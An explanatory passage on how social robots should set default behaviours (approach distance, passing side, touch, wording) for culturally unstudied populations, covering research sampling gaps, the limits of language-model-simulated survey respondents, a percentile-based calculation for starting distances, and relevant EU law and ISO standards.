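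In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion or health. An organisation usually needs the person's explicit consent or another specific exception to use such data. Nationality is not on the list, but the rule may still apply if a robot uses nationality to guess someone's religion or ethnic origin.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race or religion. Recognising a sari probably falls outside this ban because clothing is not a bodily characteristic, though data protection rules could still apply. The Act also bans inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that greeted employees at an EU office would therefore probably break the law if it adjusted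 its bow to the stress in their faces.

*S.E.A.G.R* says that entering a public space doesn't count as consent to a face scan. It calls for clear notices, an explicit opt-in and a way to use the robot without being scanned. Organisers could also avoid storing nationality. If a visitor chooses "nod, no handshake" when she registers, the robot needs only that choice to greet her as she wishes.

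## What to set for people nobody has studied

A cultural profile is useful only if someone has studied the group it describes. Many people belong to an unsampled population, a group whose robot preferences nobody has studied. A robot that works among them still needs a default for each behaviour, a setting it uses until it has information about the person in front of it.

### Who is missing from the research

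*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's leading conference between 2006 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society most research participants come from. Only 259 of the studies gave a location. The United States appeared 112 times, Japan 42 and Germany 18, and Western countries made up about three-quarters of the total. The review names no location in Africa or South America.

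Only 68 studies reported how many participants they had of each nationality. Of their 9,977 participants, 64% were American and 543 (5.4%) came from countries outside the high-income group. Of those 543, 502 were Chinese, Indian or South African. The other 41 came from Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and Ukraine, which together have more than 700 million inhabitants.

The true shares could differ, since most studies reported neither location nor nationality. But a team that compares cultures has more reason to record nationality than one that tests students at its own university, so participants in the studies that didn't record it may be even less varied.

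Some groups in well-studied countries have also rarely been studied. Of the 270 studies that described education clearly, 239 had highly educated participants, and only one included people with no education. American farm workers who left school at 14 may have been studied nearly as little as Nigerian ones.

More recent work has the same gap. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of social-robot experiments in virtual and augmented reality, found that most participants were university students and that the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, was nearly absent. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) drew on their combined 42 years of putting robots in public places in North America and Europe, and on interviews with six other researchers, which added views from Asia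 and Australia. They acknowledge they had not yet consulted an expert with a Global South perspective.

### Six ways to choose a setting

A designer with no data on a group has roughly six options:

| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use one worldwide setting | Groups differ too little to matter | It puts the robot on the wrong side of the pavement in some countries |
| Borrow from the most similar studied group | Groups that share a region or language also share this preference | Neighbours can want very different things |
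| Copy local human norms | People want from a robot what they want from one another | People may see the robot as a machine or a servant |
| Simulate respondents with a language model | The model has learned how this group feels and how much its members differ | It may reproduce what outsiders write about the group |
| Ask the user | The user has time, understands the question and answers frankly | A passer-by is gone before the robot finishes speaking |
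| Observe and adjust | People show discomfort, and the robot can recognise it | People who dislike the robot avoid it |

The 42-country survey lets designers copy human norms in many places that have no robot data, but where robot data exist, the match is mixed. Germans in the survey wanted strangers about 90 cm away, and Germans in Eresha's experiment stood 86 cm from two small robots. Saudis in the survey wanted strangers farther away than Germans did, but Arab participants in Eresha's experiment stood closer to the robots than Germans did. If the Saudi figure is representative of those participants, the survey would have predicted the wrong direction for them.

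Asking people what they prefer works best in a home, where the robot has time and the answer stays useful for years. A polite person may say yes to "Is this close enough?" whatever she feels. She can be frank more easily if the robot shows her two distances and asks which is better.

Observation can also miss people who avoid the robot. Suppose a robot passes 100 people a day at 60 cm, and 30 of them dislike it so much that they take another street the next morning. The robot now meets only the 70 people who don't mind, so developers could wrongly conclude from its records that 60 cm suits everyone. They can check for this by counting how many people use the street before and after they deploy the robot.

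### Simulated respondents and borrowed data

Designers could try to fill the gap cheaply by simulating people's answers with a language model. For example, a designer could describe a 60-year-old market trader in Kano and ask the model how far away she would want a robot to stop. Repeating this with hundreds of invented people would produce answers that look like survey data.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared such answers with a real survey of 30 European countries. Two small open-weight models answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, health and immigration, using descriptions of 685 real respondents from each country. When the descriptions gave only age and sex, the better model's averages did not track the real differences between countries (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation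 to 0.52, and adding further personal details gave no consistent improvement. Within each country, the model's answers hardly matched those of individuals, with a median correlation of 0.03 at best, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary statistical model using five personal characteristics.

Wang predicted each country's average from the real averages of other countries in its region. These predictions were more accurate than the language model's on 41 of the 42 questions. The typical error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the language model, on a scale where the full range of answers is 1.

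Borrowing a neighbouring country's figure is still risky for distance. Romania and Bulgaria share a border but were near opposite ends of the 42-country survey, and using Bulgaria's figure for Romania would be wrong by at least 40 cm. Austria and Hungary, also neighbours, were near opposite ends too. Borrowing also requires data from a neighbour, and most regions have none for robot distance.

How a designer asks a question can also distort a simulation. Wang's model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, and on ten of them a higher number on the answer scale meant less of what the question asked about. Labeling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. Wang suggests that the models recover what people say publicly about a country better than what residents report about themselves. The models did well on trust in the police and poorly on income, health and safety. Comfort near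 a robot is also self-reported, and in most countries hardly anyone has written about it.

#### Whose views the models reproduce

Models tend to give Western answers when they aren't told to represent a particular country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person" and placed their answers on a chart that groups countries by their values. The answers fell among those of Catholic European countries and varied much less than real people's answers.

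The loss of variety is worse for some countries than others. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested 16 models and model variants on 10,000 answers from 12 countries. The most accurate one, which had trained on answers to other questions in the same survey, matched 57.9% of people's answers, compared with 52.6% for always giving the most common answer to each question. That model kept 70% to 87% of the real spread of answers in WEIRD countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Making its output more random did not restore the variety.

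Designers need to know this spread to choose a distance that suits most people and not just the average person. Suppose a simulation matches a group's average distance exactly but keeps only 11% of a real spread of 23 cm. The distance that appears to be enough for 80% of people would be enough for only about 54%. Ziaei's 11% comes from six questions about values and society, so the loss of spread for distance could be smaller or larger.

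Models also have trouble with space. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how models interpret words that mark things as near or far, such as "this" and "that", in English and Chinese. People almost never chose "All of the above" (about 0.5% of answers), because a thing can't be both near and far. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 36% to 56% of the English cases and up to 60% of the Chinese ones. Newer models may well do better, but interpreting these words is easier than judging how a person feels with a robot at arm's length.

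A simulation's design can also partly determine its result. In Tan and colleagues' simulated encounters, the formulas limited preferred clearance to between 0.3 and 1.2 metres, so no simulated pedestrian could prefer more, whatever the language model answered.

Simulated people are more convincing when they are based on long interviews with real people. Ziaei cites work in which models based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a designer who can interview someone for two hours could use that time to test the robot with them directly.

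A better use of simulation is to improve a study before real people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes researchers who used simulated participants to find questions that people might misread. One of them, who studied women and household workers in India, noticed that the simulated workers described real practices from a slightly different kind of employment. The researcher knew the population well enough to catch the error, which an engineer with no local knowledge would probably have missed.

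### Working out a starting distance

A designer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before choosing a distance. Suppose every centimetre too close bothers people four times as much as every centimetre too far. Moving the robot back by 1 cm then saves 4 units of discomfort for each person who wants it farther away, and costs 1 unit for each person who doesn't. It is worth moving back as long as

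4 × (share who want it farther away) > 1 × (share who don't)

The two sides are equal when 20% of people want the robot farther away, so the best setting is the 80th percentile of preferred distance. In general, if being too close is k times as bad as being too far, the best percentile is k / (k + 1).

If preferences follow a bell curve, the 80th percentile is the average plus 0.84 standard deviations. Eresha's figures for how far people stood from the robots give these results:

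| Group | Average | Standard deviation | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 65.8 cm | 19.7 cm | 82 cm |
| German | 85.6 cm | 26.3 cm | 108 cm |
| Unknown | 75.7 cm | 27.1 cm | 98 cm |

For an unknown group, the robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. People within a group differ, with a typical standard deviation of 23.2 cm, and the averages of whole groups differ too. The Arab and German averages are 19.8 cm apart, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.0 cm between groups. The two combine like this:

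√(23.2² + 14.0²) ≈ 27.1 cm

These numbers illustrate the method and are not recommended settings. They come from 24 people and two motionless, knee-high robots. A waist-high robot rolling towards someone could need much more room.

The calculation shows why the average is a poor default when standing too close is a worse mistake than standing too far away. A robot that used 98 cm for both groups would cause about 25% more total discomfort for Arabs and 8% more for Germans than it would at each group's own best setting. At the overall average of 76 cm, the increase would be only 6% for Arabs but about 93% for Germans.

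How much worse it is for a robot to be too close than too far matters at least as much as the group. If both mistakes were equally bad, the setting for an unknown group would be 76 cm, and if being too close were nine times as bad, it would be 110 cm. No experiment has measured this ratio, so the designer has to choose it, preferably after asking local people which mistake they mind more.

### Learning from the first ten people

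Once a few local people have tried the robot, the designer has to decide how far to trust them. Ten people are too few to rely on completely but too many to ignore. Partial pooling is a statistical method that estimates a group's preference from its own data and from other groups' data, leaning on the others less as its own data grow. With the figures above, the weight on local data after n people is

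n / (n + 23.2² / 14.0²) ≈ n / (n + 2.75)

| Local people tested | Weight on local data | Weight on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 30 | 92% | 8% |

Suppose ten people in a new town choose an average distance of 100 cm. The estimate for the town is 0.78 × 100 + 0.22 × 75.7 ≈ 95 cm. Because local people will differ from one another and the estimate may be a little off, the robot's new default would be about 20 cm farther, or about 115 cm. If the ten had averaged 60 cm, the default would be about 84 cm.

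The weights depend heavily on how much groups really differ, and researchers can hardly estimate that from two groups. If the true standard deviation between groups were 7 cm instead of 14 cm, data from ten local people should get 48% of the weight. If it were 28 cm, they should get 94%. The starting distance changes less, from 96 cm in the first case to 106 cm in the second. Researchers would need data from many more groups to know how quickly local data should replace it.

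The formula also assumes that the ten people are typical of those the robot will meet. Ten engineering students in Lagos may be a poor guide to what market traders there prefer, however much weight the formula gives the students.

### A different default for each behaviour

The method works for distance because a robot can adjust its distance by a few centimetres at a time and a small error does little harm. Other behaviours need different rules.

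#### Distance can start wide and shrink

A robot can begin at a wide distance and use people's reactions to find a better one. For example, it could move its default distance 1 cm closer after each person who didn't find it too close, and 4 cm back after each person who did. These steps balance when one person in five finds the robot too close, so the default settles around the 80th percentile of people's closest comfortable distances, without the robot knowing anyone's nationality. Psychologists use similar rules to measure how faint a sound people can hear.

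The rule works only if the robot can reliably detect discomfort. If it notices discomfort in only half of the people who feel it, it will settle at a distance that is too close for 40% of people instead of 20%. Developers should therefore set a minimum safe distance that learning cannot change, and check the robot's readings by asking some people whether it is too close.

#### Passing side must match the place

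A robot choosing which side to pass on can't take the middle as a cautious option, because the other person is walking there. It also has to switch from right to left in one step, because a gradual change would steer it toward people.

Pedestrians in the ACME recordings mostly passed on the same side as local traffic, so the traffic rule is a good first guess. A developer can easily check it by watching people in the corridor where the robot will operate. If 70% of people there keep left, there is only about a 3% chance that most of 21 independent passers-by will keep right. The developer should rely on these observations rather than on an average across countries.

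#### Touch waits for an invitation

Weighing the harm of each mistake leads to a much stricter rule for touch. If an unwanted pat is 20 times as bad as a missing one, the robot should pat people without asking only where more than 95% would welcome it. Nobody knows that share for an unstudied group, and asking takes a few seconds, so the robot should ask first.

People may also misread a touch they haven't asked for. When Ren and Belpaeme had language models describe touches for different emotions, readers could generally recognise anger, fear, love and sympathy, but had more trouble with embarrassment, pride and envy. A robot that took its gestures from a language model could confuse people even if they didn't mind the contact.

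A robot that can safely catch people needs their agreement to be caught during setup, because it shouldn't wait for an invitation when someone is about to fall.

#### Wording can start neutral

Neutral wording means short, complete sentences without first names or strings of apologies, such as "Your tablets are ready. Would you like them now?" In languages that mark respect, the robot has to pick a form, and the one for an adult stranger is usually the best start, because being too formal with a grandmother is easier to put right than talking to her like a child. The robot can then ask how she would like to be addressed. It shouldn't just copy the way she speaks, since she may expect more respectful forms than she uses herself.

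*Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) recommends that household robots use lights and short tunes where speech would interrupt people. It suggests that sounds can cross language barriers, but people in different places may disagree about which tune is cheerful, so it is worth asking a few local people what a sound means to them.

The same guidelines suggest that the robot should stay in the background by default and let people choose which minor reminders they get, but that nobody should be able to turn off a warning about a gas leak.

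### Why caution is not neutral

Critics can object that these defaults favour robots that keep away from people, which has its own drawbacks. A robot that stops well back can seem cold. Chinese participants in Joosse's survey rated the farthest positions lower again. Someone who is hard of hearing may miss what a distant robot says, and someone who can't get out of bed may be unable to reach the glass it brings. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) describes a robot carrying medical supplies that must either pass very close to a pedestrian or critically delay the delivery.

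Yielding can also backfire. The early-yielding robot in Tan and colleagues' simulation hit pedestrians more often than the others did.

The usual argument for keeping a robot distant by default is that people can step forward or call it over, whereas someone it has already frightened can't undo the experience. This is a good argument for a delivery robot that meets healthy adults on a wide pavement, but a much weaker one for a robot approaching a person in bed, who can't step forward and may not be able to call.

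The calculation can account for this by treating too far as worse than too close. If too far were four times as bad for a robot that hands people drinks, the best setting would be the 20th percentile, or about 53 cm with the figures for an unknown group. The objection therefore holds against using one cautious setting for every job, but not against starting farther away where people can easily bring the robot closer. It is weaker against waiting for permission to touch, since a robot can ask from close by and still help at once.

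### What standards and guidelines require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for robots that work around the public. Robot-safety researchers have criticised the 2014 edition, which covers personal care robots, for treating public spaces like homes and offices. They point out that it doesn't require protection for pedestrians and bystanders, and that crowds and local distance norms also affect safety.

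A replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. A 2024 ISO draft has sections on mental stress, physical contact, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots, most of which include a part on verification and validation. None of the headings in its general requirements mentions culture, preferred distance or tests with local people. A manufacturer could test for mental stress with local people, but the headings alone don't show that it would have to.

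ISO is also developing a series on robots in public areas. *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) is an overview, published while the other parts were still under development. It describes the people around such robots as "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained". The proposal for Part 3 would specify navigation that respects human comfort and expectations, and it attributes jerky movement to robots planning only two or three seconds ahead. According to ISO, a working group had prepared a draft by June 2026. Planning further ahead should help everywhere, but a robot that moves smoothly can still use the wrong side of a corridor.

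Safety research has a similar emphasis. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or social and ethical questions.

Published guidelines cover local people in more detail than the standards' headings do, but they are voluntary. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya reject a universal design and recommend that local groups help design the robots they will use. They acknowledge that their principles still need to be tested in experiments. In their checklist, Liang and colleagues tell researchers to visit a site at the time of day when the robot will work there, test the robot on site, and give the public a way to contact them. These steps are mainly meant to help a study run smoothly, and they don't include measuring which distance local people prefer.

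One of Liang's co-authors found that even a local test can be misleading. Their robot worked in a university hall that people normally walked straight through, but on a rainy day they stood waiting for the weather to clear. Ten people tested that day might have chosen a different distance from ten people hurrying to a lecture, so a designer who tests only ten people should spread the tests over several days.

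Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya want people to be able to switch a robot off whenever it malfunctions or they no longer want it. Their example is Pepper, whose emergency button is on its back, just below the neck. That may be enough for an owner who has read the manual, but a stranger who wants Pepper to stop coming towards her would have to know about the button and walk round behind the robot to press it.
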